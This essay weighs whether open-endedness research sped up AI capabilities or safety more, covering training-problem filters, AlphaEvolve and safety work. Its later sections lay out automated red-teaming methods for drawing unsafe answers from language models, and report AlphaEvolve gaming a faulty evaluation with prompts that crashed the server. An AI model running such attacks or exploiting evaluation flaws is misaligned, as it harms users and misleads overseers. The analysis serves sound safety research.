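Outsiders have pressed AI developers harder for disclosure since 2023, but mostly about safety, copyright and the social effects of AI. Three disclosure schemes show how little the public learns about training methods.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average score fell from 58 to about 40 in the 2025 edition, partly because the researchers had changed the questions and added new companies. The questions cover the stages of training, the purpose of each stage and the total compute used, including compute for research. That total would include failed experiments without listing them separately. No question covers how much any particular method contributed.

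The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more. Signatories must keep a document that describes the training process and its main techniques, along with key design choices and the reasons for them. The EU's AI Office and national regulators can request this part of the document, but companies that build on the model receive only a shorter version. The public gets only a summary of the training data, which the EU's AI Act requires separately. For the most capable models, signatories also report to the AI Office how training differs from that of their earlier models.

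California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose almost nothing about training methods. When developers of frontier models release a new model, they must publish a report that covers its intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how they manage those risks. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish.

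| Scheme | Who sees the information | Training methods | Effect of each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index | Everyone, if the developer chooses to publish | Stages and their purposes | No |
| EU code of practice | Mainly regulators, on request | Techniques, main choices and reasons | Only if the developer gives it as a reason |
| SB 53 | The public and a state office | No | No |

Of the three, the EU document is the most likely to include where a method came from, since a developer might explain that it chose an optimizer because of published results. It would probably still omit AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini. A faster kernel speeds up training without changing the model's design, so a developer could describe the model fully without mentioning the kernel.

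### What a useful disclosure would contain

For a deployed improvement such as the Gemini kernel, outsiders would need the following to judge how much credit a field deserves:

- the number of problems the team tried, the number it improved and the number of improvements it put into use
- the baseline, the size of the gain with a margin of error, and the share of total compute that the improved part takes up
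- the computing and staff time spent on the search, including failed runs
- results from at least one simpler method with the same language model, evaluator and budget
- the background material and hints that engineers gave the system, and any earlier work they knew they were using
- how long the improvement stayed in use, and what replaced it

The fourth item matters most for open-endedness, and rerunning the search with a simpler database on a few problems would supply it.

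Developers could disclose most of this without exposing the improvement itself. Google could report, to use invented numbers, that it had tried AlphaEvolve on 60 kernels and put 9 of the results into use, and that the simpler database had achieved four-fifths of the average gain. A competitor could not rebuild a kernel from figures like these. If a company considered even these figures too sensitive, it could give them to an auditor who would publish only the comparison between the two databases.

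## Whether the gains would have come anyway

Suppose Google published that comparison and it showed that the archive doubled the gains from AlphaEvolve's searches. Open-endedness research would then have both influenced and improved the system. The field's counterfactual contribution could still be close to zero, because another team might have added something just as good a month later.

### Discoveries that several people made

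People often make the same discovery independently. In the best-known early study of this, a 1922 paper summarized in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. Most of the repeats came within the same decade, according to *A collection of existing parts*. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

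The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He called discoveries with several independent finders *multiples* and those with only one finder *singletons*, and he thought the singletons were the exceptions that needed explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". It also gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Cavendish's case is unusually good evidence because publishing a discovery normally stops other people from looking for it. Nobody knew of his results, so we can see what happened without them.

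Merton's hypothesis is hard to refute. If only one person made a discovery, a defender can always say that rivals were close and gave up when they read about it. But Merton was right that the pattern of independent multiple discovery is easy to notice. He listed scientists, historians, lawyers, engineers and many others who had pointed it out over the previous century and a half (Merton 1963).

### From a list of cases to a rate

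A list of multiples doesn't show how common they are. Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases would be about half of the important inventions in the period they covered if there were 300, but about 1% if there were 15,000. Merton's list of 261 cases, which (Roughly) Daily mentions, has the same problem. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* lists several later attempts to estimate the rate.

A simple model shows what such a rate would tell us about replaceability. Suppose that teams find each possible discovery at random, with an average of λ finders, and that nobody stops looking when somebody else publishes. The number of finders then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. For any one finder, the chance that somebody else would also have made the discovery is 1 − e^(−λ). Among discoveries that anybody makes, the share with two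 or more finders is:

(1 − e^(−λ) − λe^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

| Average number of finders (λ) | Discoveries that are multiples | Finders whom somebody else could have replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 42% | 63% |
| 3 | 84% | 95% |

The last column is always higher because each multiple has several finders. A typical researcher is therefore more replaceable than the share of multiples suggests. The recorded share is probably too low, since in reality many rivals stop when somebody else publishes. But the model covers only whether a replacement would have come along, not when, and a delay of 30 years is very different from a delay of a month.

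### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

In 2024, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth started an online discussion called *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*. He argued that people who want to know which parts of scientific history were predictable should study multiples, which are discoveries that several people made independently. He thought researchers who want to make a difference should instead learn from "singular" discoveries, which nobody else was anywhere close to making. He complained that nobody seemed to have compiled a list of them.

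It is hard to list discoveries that would not have come soon anyway, because a discovery with a single famous finder may still have had close competition. Watson and Crick's rivals were perhaps a few months from the structure of DNA, or a year at most. A reply in *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* points out that we can rarely confirm that nobody else was close to a discovery unless other scientists ignored it for a long time, as they did with Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, which several scientists rediscovered decades later. Mendel got the credit for being first, but his work seems to have made little difference, because genetics took off from the rediscoveries.

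According to the reply, the field may have been ready for discoveries that people accepted quickly, such as Einstein's and Shannon's. Rivals might have been close behind and stopped when they heard about the result. This is possible, but quick acceptance is weak evidence for it. Recognizing a good solution is often much easier than finding one, so experts could immediately accept an idea that they would not have had for another 20 years.

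### Choosing training problems of middling difficulty

A recent case from AI is more precisely dated and better documented. Developers train language models to reason by having them attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarding the correct attempts. A model learns little from problems it always or never solves, so it makes sense to concentrate on those it solves some of the time.

One route to this idea was *unsupervised environment design*, in which an algorithm chooses or generates the levels that an agent trains on. This research is closely related to open-endedness. Michael Dennis led the paper that introduced unsupervised environment design and also co-wrote the formal definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues. Many of the field's methods look for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman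 and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual estimates of regret mostly tracked the agent's success rate instead, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed scoring each level by its *learnability*:

p(1 − p)

Here p is the agent's success rate. One justification for the formula is that p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so their product roughly estimates the expected improvement. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. By default, Rutherford and colleagues' method tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores and draws half of each training batch from them. It beat the existing methods in four simulated domains, including robot navigation. The researchers took the formula from a 2023 paper by Tzannetos and colleagues, and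 compared their aim to that of a 2018 paper by Florensa and colleagues on goals of intermediate difficulty.

In February 2025, *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster and Foerster, 2025) applied the method to language models by treating each maths question as a level. Foerster had also worked on *No Regrets*, so the idea clearly came from there. In a later version of the paper, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy on primary-school maths problems from 40.5% to 53.2%, and choosing questions by learnability raised it to 55.9%. Choosing questions this way also got the model to 53.2% in less than a third of the training steps.

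A month after Foster and Foerster's first version, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, reached a similar rule from the algebra of a training method. They work at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. The method, called GRPO, has the model write a group of G answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward r with the others:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

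Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all G answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the *gradient*, which is used to update the model.

To find how often this happens, suppose that each answer is independently correct with probability p. All G answers are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a wasted group is:

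p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Wasted groups, G = 8 | Wasted groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92.3% | 85.1% |

At p = 0.5 and G = 8, for example, the chance is 2 × 0.5⁸, or 1 in 128. A success rate of 0.05 gives the same figures as 0.95.

Yu and colleagues noticed that the share of problems with perfect scores kept rising during training, so each batch contained fewer useful problems. Their solution, *dynamic sampling*, discards every problem whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong and draws more until the batch is full.

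The two rules are closely related. With groups of two, the chance that the answers differ is 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p), which is exactly twice the learnability. Dynamic sampling is more lenient with larger groups. A problem with p = 0.8 has only 64% of the maximum learnability, but it passes the filter 83% of the time when G is 8 and 97% of the time when G is 16.

Dynamic sampling seemed to help a great deal. Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time, and the last, dynamic sampling, raised the model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any step. The gain might have been different in another order. Later results are less favourable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that with groups of eight answers, the filter used more computing and did not improve accuracy. Its explanation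 is that the filter can remove the correct answers to a problem and leave the wrong ones. The rule in *DAPO* discards whole groups, so the two papers may not have tested quite the same thing. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter also discards many hard problems that the model could learn from with more attempts.

### Whether ByteDance found the idea independently

| Date | Work | Which problems it favours | Earlier curriculum research it cites |
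|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Rutherford and colleagues | Those with the highest p(1 − p) | Florensa, Tzannetos |
| February 2025 | Foster and Foerster | Those with the highest p(1 − p) | Florensa, Tzannetos, Rutherford |
| March 2025 | *DAPO* | Those with at least one right and one wrong answer | None |
| April 2025 | Bae and colleagues | Those with success rates in a middle band, such as 0.25 to 0.75 | Florensa, Tzannetos |

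Yu and colleagues probably did not get the rule from environment design. None of the 39 references in *DAPO* is to a paper on curricula or environment design, and anyone who used GRPO and counted the wasted groups could have reached the same rule without such work. The team also had only about a month to read Foster and Foerster's paper, adopt the idea and train a 32-billion-parameter model with it.

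It is less clear that they found the idea entirely on their own. They cite PRIME, another paper from February 2025, which had already filtered problems by the model's success rate. They may have got the idea from PRIME, or PRIME may have drawn on curriculum research.

The entry from April is a mixed case. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, cite neither Foster and Foerster nor *DAPO*, but they cite the older curriculum papers, PRIME, and a theory from education that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond their current ability. They proved that the distance between the starting model and the best model that training could reach on a problem is at least about p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β sets how strongly training penalizes changes to the model. The bound is highest at p = 0.5 and contains the formula used by Rutherford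 and colleagues, but Bae, Hong and colleagues reached it through a different argument.

Other groups developed similar methods. In the later version of their paper, Foster and Foerster list several papers that they say appeared after theirs and support some of its findings. One is about Llama 4, for which Meta also filtered out questions with zero advantage. Another is *Kimi k1.5* (2025), but Moonshot posted it on 22 January, before Foster and Foerster's paper appeared. Kimi's rule was also slightly different because it favoured the problems that the model failed most often.

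Whether all these teams made "the same" discovery depends on how precisely we describe it. Many people, including teachers, have had the general idea of avoiding problems that are too easy or too hard. Far fewer have ranked problems by p(1 − p), and those who did knew the curriculum literature. The general description is more useful for judging whether the discovery was replaceable, because what matters is whether a substitute would have worked about as well. Language-model researchers did adopt a substitute, dynamic sampling, and in August 2026 *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) was still building on it and using *DAPO* as a baseline.

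If Foster and Foerster had never written their paper, other developers would probably have started filtering problems at most a few weeks later, and perhaps just as soon. The counterfactual contribution of curriculum research as a whole is harder to judge, because that research may have shaped what people considered obvious by 2025. But the algebra of GRPO is reason enough to filter problems, so the contribution was probably small too.

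### A circuit that other tools also simplified

In most cases we have to guess what a substitute would have done. The TPU circuit that AlphaEvolve simplified is an exception. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily, but synthesis tools, which turn the source code describing the hardware into a detailed design of the chip's logic, later found the same improvement as AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve therefore added roughly nothing to the finished chip's performance.

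Novikov and colleagues argue that the result still shows AlphaEvolve can improve the source code itself and find optimizations early in the design process. An early fix may save work, since engineers can account for it in later decisions. Novikov and colleagues don't say how much time it saved in this case.

A citation search or an ablation would not have shown that the circuit simplification would have come anyway. AlphaEvolve did find it, and comparing the source code before and after would show a real improvement. This case was easy to check because chip designers routinely run synthesis tools. The scheduling rule and the faster kernel had no such automatic second attempt, so we can infer little from the circuit about whether Google would have found those improvements without AlphaEvolve.

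### Estimating how long the delay would have been

One approach is to count the rival groups and estimate each one's chance of success. Suppose three groups are working on a problem and each has a 10% chance of solving it in any month. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so the expected wait is about 3.7 months.

This assumes that the groups fail independently, but they often read the same papers and share blind spots. If there is a 20% chance that all three are missing some idea, and discovering it would then take five years, the expected delay rises to about 15 months. Companies also keep projects secret, so there may be more rivals than outsiders can count. But there may be fewer if some of them trained in the field whose contribution we are trying to measure. Those rivals would not exist without the field, though a smaller field might still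 have produced them.

A more direct approach is to measure the time between independent finds, but long gaps go unrecorded when publication leads rivals to stop. Imagine ten discoveries for which the next finder would have taken 1, 1, 2, 6, 12, 24, 36, 48, 60 and 60 months, an average of 25. If news of each discovery reaches all rivals after two months and they stop, the record will contain only the three shortest gaps, which average 1.3 months. Lists of multiples may therefore make discoveries look far more replaceable than they are. Neglected discoveries produce the opposite error. Mendel was decades ahead of the scientists who rediscovered his laws, but he did not bring genetics forward by decades, because hardly anyone used his work in the meantime. For the training filter, we also can't be sure which finds were independent.

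We could instead ask experts how long an idea would have taken to appear without its discoverer. They can consider things that dates leave out, such as whether a rival's approach was likely to work. But ideas look more obvious in hindsight, and the people who know a subject best often have a stake in who gets the credit. Experts can also get even simple facts about timing wrong, as Foster and Foerster did with *Kimi k1.5*. Their judgements would be more reliable if they recorded them before the discovery, for example by regularly forecasting when somebody will solve each of a set of open problems. But nobody can make such a forecast for an idea that has not occurred to anyone, and a field's contribution might be largest in those cases.

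These errors don't cancel out predictably, so a range is better than a single figure. For the training filter, zero to two months seems reasonable. For AlphaEvolve's program database, we don't know how much the archive helps, so a substitute might have needed to provide very little benefit to match it.

### When a field matters through its agenda

A defender of open-endedness can accept all this and reply that a field's main contribution is its agenda, the questions its researchers keep working on when few others care about them. Ogburn and Thomas thought inventions were inevitable only once their preconditions were in place. Somebody has to create those preconditions, and a field may do so even if outsiders could have produced any one of its results.

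Small delays can also add up. Suppose a field produces ten results, each of which would have come two months later without the field. If the results are independent, each is delayed by only two months, but if each builds on the one before, the last could arrive 20 months late. Twenty months is an upper limit, because rivals might skip some steps or speed up once the subject became fashionable.

Work on training problems gives the reply some support. Filtering can only select from existing problems, and an improving model eventually solves nearly all of them. Researchers in environment design have long studied the next step, making new problems. Foster and Foerster suggested doing this for language models by building on ACCEL, a method that alters useful levels to create new ones.

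Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Frontier Learning*, using programs that generate puzzles from adjustable settings, such as how many numbers a puzzle contains and how large they are. The system stores promising combinations of settings, makes small changes to them and sometimes tries random combinations. It scores each puzzle by a simple estimate of regret, which is zero if the model never solves the puzzle and otherwise equals the share of attempts that failed. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once scores 7/8 and one solved seven times scores 1/8. Learnability gives these two puzzles the same score, so the regret estimate puts more weight than learnability does on puzzles the model can only just solve.

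The method beat training on a fixed set of problems across five reasoning tasks and three model families, with the largest advantage in long training runs. On one task, DICE, it scored 71.8 compared with 33.3, because the other methods stopped improving. Faro and colleagues cite Foster and Foerster, *DAPO* and Bae and colleagues together as examples of filtering, which fits the view that any of the three could have supplied that step. The store of levels, the regret score and the small changes all have close precedents in environment design.

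But Faro and colleagues tested the method only on tasks for which a program can generate puzzles and check the answers. Others might also have pursued the same agenda without the field. Faro and colleagues cite other work that generates problems in advance or through self-play, and frontier developers have a commercial reason to look for new training problems when the old ones run out. Open-endedness researchers were asking how to make such problems years before language-model developers needed them, so the field may well have saved some time. The amount is harder to estimate than it was for the filter, because there is no rival paper from the following month for comparison.

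## Whether open-endedness has helped safety more than capabilities

Open-endedness research may have slightly sped up the development of some AI capabilities. If it sped up the development of safeguards more, it made differential progress, which gives people who worry about AI's risks a reason to welcome it. Researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind have applied the field's ideas to safety work and published detailed experiments.

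### Searching for many kinds of harmful prompt

Developers look for a model's weaknesses by *red teaming*, or trying to make it misbehave before the public can. Automated searches for harmful prompts tend to find one trick that works and repeat it, so the developer ends up with hundreds of prompts that exploit the same weakness. A search that keeps its prompts varied is therefore useful even if its most effective prompt is no better.

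Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used MAP-Elites for this purpose. Their archive is a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and ten styles of attack, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt of its kind so far. One round of the search works as follows:

1. The system picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
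2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, first for the risk category and then for the style. The system discards rewrites that are too close to the original.
3. The model under test answers the new prompt.
4. Another language model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that drew the less safe answer gets the cell.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, as judged by GPT-4. For two less carefully trained models, the figure was 98%. Without the similarity check in step 2, the success rate against Llama 2 rose from 92% to 99%, but only because the search copied the same effective wording into many cells, so the grid alone did not ensure variety.

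Samvelyan and colleagues also tested two weakened versions, and both did worse. The first wrote every prompt from scratch, much like AlphaEvolve's "no evolution" version. The second kept the archive but rewrote each prompt only within its own cell. Because the second isolates goal switching between cells, it tests the field's own idea more cleanly than AlphaEvolve's published ablations do.

They then trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 of the prompts and compared the model before and after.

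| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to 300 other prompts from the same method | 92% | 0.3% |
| Unsafe answers after a new search against the retrained model | 92% | 39% |
| Success of PAIR, a different attack method | 14% | 0% |
| Score on GSM8K (primary-school maths) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The second row is more realistic than the first, because real attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. Even so, the training more than halved the search's success rate and barely changed the capability scores. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from variety, because the experiment didn't include a model trained on the same number of prompts from a simpler method.

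Meta adopted the method quickly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the models, lists Rainbow Teaming among several techniques for generating extra adversarial examples for safety training, and cites Mouret and Clune for MAP-Elites. Nine of the Rainbow Teaming paper's twelve authors had worked on it at Meta, which probably explains how the idea reached Llama 3. But most of Llama 3's safety data came from people, and Meta reports no separate effect for the Rainbow Teaming prompts. The evidence that open-endedness research influenced Llama 3 is about as good as it is for AlphaEvolve's database, but in both cases there is little evidence of what the borrowed idea contributes to the finished product.

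### Rewarding new attacks

A second approach trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a reward for novelty to the usual reward for drawing out a harmful answer. In words, the attacker maximizes:

harmfulness of the answer − β × (drift from natural language) + λ₀ × (randomness) + λ₁ × (new wording) + λ₂ × (new meaning)

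The last two terms compare each prompt with all the prompts the attacker has already tried. A prompt's reward therefore falls each time the attacker repeats it, which pushes the attacker to try different prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, this method found more effective and more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Simply making the attacker more random produced much less variety than this method.

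Hong and colleagues also tried it on a Llama 2 chat model that had produced no toxic answers in its developers' test. An attacker model with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew toxic answers. However, the count depends on an automatic classifier, and some of the published examples look more like confused refusals than abuse. For example, the classifier gave a 51% chance of being toxic to an answer telling the user that college football is "not a real or possible activity".

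Whether this work belongs to open-endedness is also debatable. The novelty reward closely resembles the one in novelty search, but Hong and colleagues trace it to research on curiosity in reinforcement learning. They mention Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm whose authors include Lehman, Stanley and Clune, only as a possible source of later improvements. If curiosity research counts as part of open-endedness, this paper can be added to the safety side, but curiosity's contributions to game-playing agents and robots must then be added to the capabilities side.

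Later work based on Rainbow Teaming is easier to trace. *RainbowPlus* (2025) compared an extended version of the method with the original on four safety-trained models, and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) treated the training of the attackers themselves as a quality-diversity problem. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over strategies instead of exact wordings and labels each cell of the grid with the strategy it contains. This narrows the search but helps defenders sort what they find. The most recent paper, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), drops the grid and groups prompts into "species" by the similarity of their text. These papers show that researchers still find the ideas useful for red teaming, but not how many weaknesses developers have fixed as a result.

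### Using AlphaEvolve to design a misuse detector

Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve itself for safety research. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted a cheap way to detect users asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. A second language model can check every request, but that is expensive. A *probe* is a small classifier applied to the numbers Gemini has already computed while processing a request, and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But probes trained on short requests often fail on very long ones.

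The team gave AlphaEvolve a simple probe to start from and let it generate and score about 2,500 designs. Team members were also designing new probes by hand. The table compares the starting probe with AlphaEvolve's final probe and the hand-designed probe that the team selected for further experiments.

| Error on test data | Starting probe | AlphaEvolve's probe | Hand-designed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
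| Missed attacks in very long requests | 87.9% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 35.9% | 32.1% | 26.3% |
| Missed attacks that used known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| False alarms on very long ordinary requests | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.53% | 2.64% |

AlphaEvolve closed roughly half of the gap between the starting probe and the best result the team thought possible, less than its progress during the search had suggested. Kramár and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noise in the scores, because some probes do well from a lucky random starting point and the search had partly favored those probes.

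The search also improved the probe only on the measures the team scored. The scoring left out known jailbreaks and false alarms on long ordinary requests, and AlphaEvolve's probe did worse than the starting probe on both.

AlphaEvolve's probe and the hand-designed one were statistically tied, with the hand-designed probe scoring higher 51% of the time when the team resampled its results. AlphaEvolve also independently arrived at a version of the team's main idea, which is to judge a request by its most suspicious parts instead of an average over the whole text. As with the TPU circuit, which other tools also simplified, people would have had an equally good result without AlphaEvolve.

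The findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Those probes may not draw on AlphaEvolve's design at all, since the team chose the hand-designed probe for its later experiments. AlphaEvolve might still have saved some labour, but the team says it took a lot of extra work to build and repair the evaluation before a search gave useful results.

### The risks that open-ended systems add

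The field could also make safety harder. In a 2020 paper, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued that open-ended search poses its own safety problems because the creativity that makes it valuable also makes it hard to predict. Restrictions tight enough to rule out every dangerous result might also rule out the discoveries developers wanted. The three researchers asked whether anyone could control such systems without losing their creativity, and suggested that artificial life researchers, whom evolution had long surprised, could help find out.

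Hughes and colleagues, who expect superhuman AI to be open-ended, also discuss safety in their 2024 paper. Their definition of open-endedness is somewhat reassuring, because a system qualifies only if its observers can learn from what it produces. If the observers are human, a system whose discoveries nobody could follow would no longer qualify. But people might understand each new result and still be unable to steer what comes next. A company could also keep running a system that people had stopped understanding, even though it no longer met the definition.

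In a 2025 position paper, Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected these risks. A system that keeps changing may not stay aligned with its developers' aims, even if it passed every test at the start.

The Gemini project produced two mild examples. When Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts for testing their probes, it sometimes made a prompt so long that the server crashed. The evaluation counted a missing answer as a success, so these prompts scored well without being real jailbreaks. In the probe search, the best late programs contained strange, hard-to-understand comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The team thinks these came from one of its own prompts, in which it asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

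A search for unusual ideas can therefore make its results harder to check, but engineers noticed and fixed the faulty evaluation. AlphaEvolve also works towards a goal that people set, so it lacks the feature that worries these critics most. Their arguments apply better to the self-improving systems that companies such as Recursive hope to build. Whether those future risks should count against the field depends on whether other companies would have built such systems without it. If they would have, researchers who studied the dangers early deserve credit for safety.

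### Checking a paper for side effects on capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose judging individual papers with separate tests for safety and for capabilities externalities. The second test matters because safety and capabilities often improve together. For example, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar images. If a paper reports only better detection, the gain may come entirely from a more accurate classifier.

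They also wrote a 15-item questionnaire for researchers about their own work. It asks how the work improves safety more than capabilities, and how it might hasten dangerous systems. One item asks whether the work helps research on any of a long list of general goals, including planning, optimization, recursive self-improvement and "open-ended goals". Many open-endedness researchers would have to answer yes, whatever the purpose of their work.

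The answers depend on the judgement of people with an interest in the result. Hendrycks and Mazeika completed a sheet for one of their earlier papers, which introduced text adventure games for testing whether agents behave morally. They acknowledged that they had made a popular software library generate text faster and that this contributed to capabilities research, but they left the box for general goals blank because other tools gave similar speedups and the effect was small. That seems fair, but a critic could just as reasonably have ticked the box.

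Rainbow Teaming does well on the first of the two tests and only partly answers the second. After the safety training, the model's scores in maths and general knowledge fell by less than a percentage point, so this use of the method did not visibly improve capabilities. But Samvelyan and colleagues used the same search to find trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answered wrongly and a larger model answered correctly. Training on those questions might well improve general knowledge. They suggest the method could drive "robust open-ended self-improvement in a wide range of applications", which comes close to describing a capabilities externality.

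### Checking a benchmark

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked a related question about safety benchmarks: do more capable models automatically score higher on them? If so, a developer could train a larger model and present the higher score as safety progress. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, and put all the benchmarks on a common scale.
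2. Find the single weighted combination of those scores that varies most among the models. This is each model's capabilities score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

With n models, no ties, and a difference dᵢ between model i's two ranks, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

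Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capabilities and 2, 1, 4, 3 on safety. Each model's two ranks differ by 1, so the Spearman correlation is ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6, or 60%. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. They score every benchmark so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethical norms (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Human preference for the model's answers (MT-Bench) | 79% |
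| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks from an automated search (TAP) | −43% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

In these results, more capable models did not resist jailbreaks better, so resistance was unlikely to improve through capability gains alone. Red-teaming research that improves it is therefore a better candidate for differential progress than research that raises MT-Bench scores.

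However, the method can't give a field a score. If open-endedness research produced a training technique that raised every model's resistance to jailbreaks by 10 points, all the models would be safer, but their ranks would not change, so the correlation would stay the same. The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample, as we would expect from Lewontin's objection to analysing variance.

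Ren and colleagues sometimes draw conclusions about whole areas of research, but these rest on a few benchmarks. They judge *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, by two sets of hard questions. More capable models answer more of these questions correctly, but their scores don't measure whether a method for supervising them works.

### A ledger for AlphaEvolve

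We could try listing what one system has done for safety and for capabilities, instead of judging the whole field. AlphaEvolve is the obvious choice because Google has published so many of its results.

| Result | Side | Published effect | What a total would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel for training Gemini | Capabilities | Training time down 1% | What engineers would have found without AlphaEvolve |
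| New scheduling rule for data centres | Both | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | What Google used those resources for |
| Parts for new neural networks | Capabilities | None | Any measurement |
| Misuse probe for Gemini | Safety | Error down from 3.53% to 2.53%, but tied with a hand-designed probe | Whether Google deployed it, and what harm it prevented |
| "Critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models" | Safety | None | Whether this means the probe or something else |
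| Correction of DNA sequencing errors | Neither | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | A reason to count it on either side |

The neural network parts, the safety mitigations and the DNA result come from the May 2026 update by Novikov and colleagues. The safety mitigations appear there as a single phrase at the end of a list. Kramár and several colleagues from the probe project appear in the update's acknowledgements, so counting the mitigations and the probe separately would probably count the same work twice.

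The ledger stops at the third column because its entries have no common unit. For the kernel, we can convert the saving into about 1.6 days of progress using a rough estimate of how fast training becomes more efficient. A similar calculation for the probe needs to know how fast detectors normally improve. Suppose that their error halves every year. The value of AlphaEvolve's probe in days is then:

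365 × ln(error without AlphaEvolve / 2.53) / ln 2

| What Google would have used otherwise | Its error | Value of AlphaEvolve's probe |
|---|---|---|
| The starting probe | 3.53% | 175 days |
| The hand-designed probe the team selected | 2.64% | 22 days |
| Another hand-designed version | 2.50% | −6 days |

The answer can be half a year or negative, depending on the comparison, and the differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The yearly halving is also invented. Researchers have estimated the trend in training efficiency from hundreds of models, but nobody has a comparable trend for safety. Such a trend could also be awkward to use. Rainbow Teaming succeeded about 92% of the time against both Llama 2 and Llama 3, which would suggest that developers made no progress against this kind of attack between the two models. If the rate of progress were zero, dividing by it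 would make any improvement worth an infinite number of days.

Even a reliable trend would solve only part of the problem. Thirty days of progress on detecting cyberattacks is not thirty days of progress on safety, just as thirty days of progress in speech recognition is not thirty days of progress towards general AI. A detector is worth more if attackers can't easily get around it and if the attacks it stops would have done serious damage, but the error rates don't measure either of these.

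The scheduling rule is also hard to credit to either safety or capabilities, because Google can use the recovered machines to train a stronger Gemini, test its safety or run a search engine. The company presumably knows roughly how it divides its computing, but outsiders don't. Google may also have used AlphaEvolve for safety or capabilities work that it has never described. The published record could understate the safety work more than the capabilities work, because capabilities results are useful in advertisements, while a company may have good security reasons not to explain how its misuse detectors work.

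Finally, turning a total for AlphaEvolve into a total for open-endedness would require deciding how much of AlphaEvolve to credit to its database, which was partly inspired by MAP-Elites, and whether island models, curiosity research and automatic curricula belong to the field.

### Effects that change sign over time

Suppose researchers solved all these problems. The balance could still depend on when they measured it.

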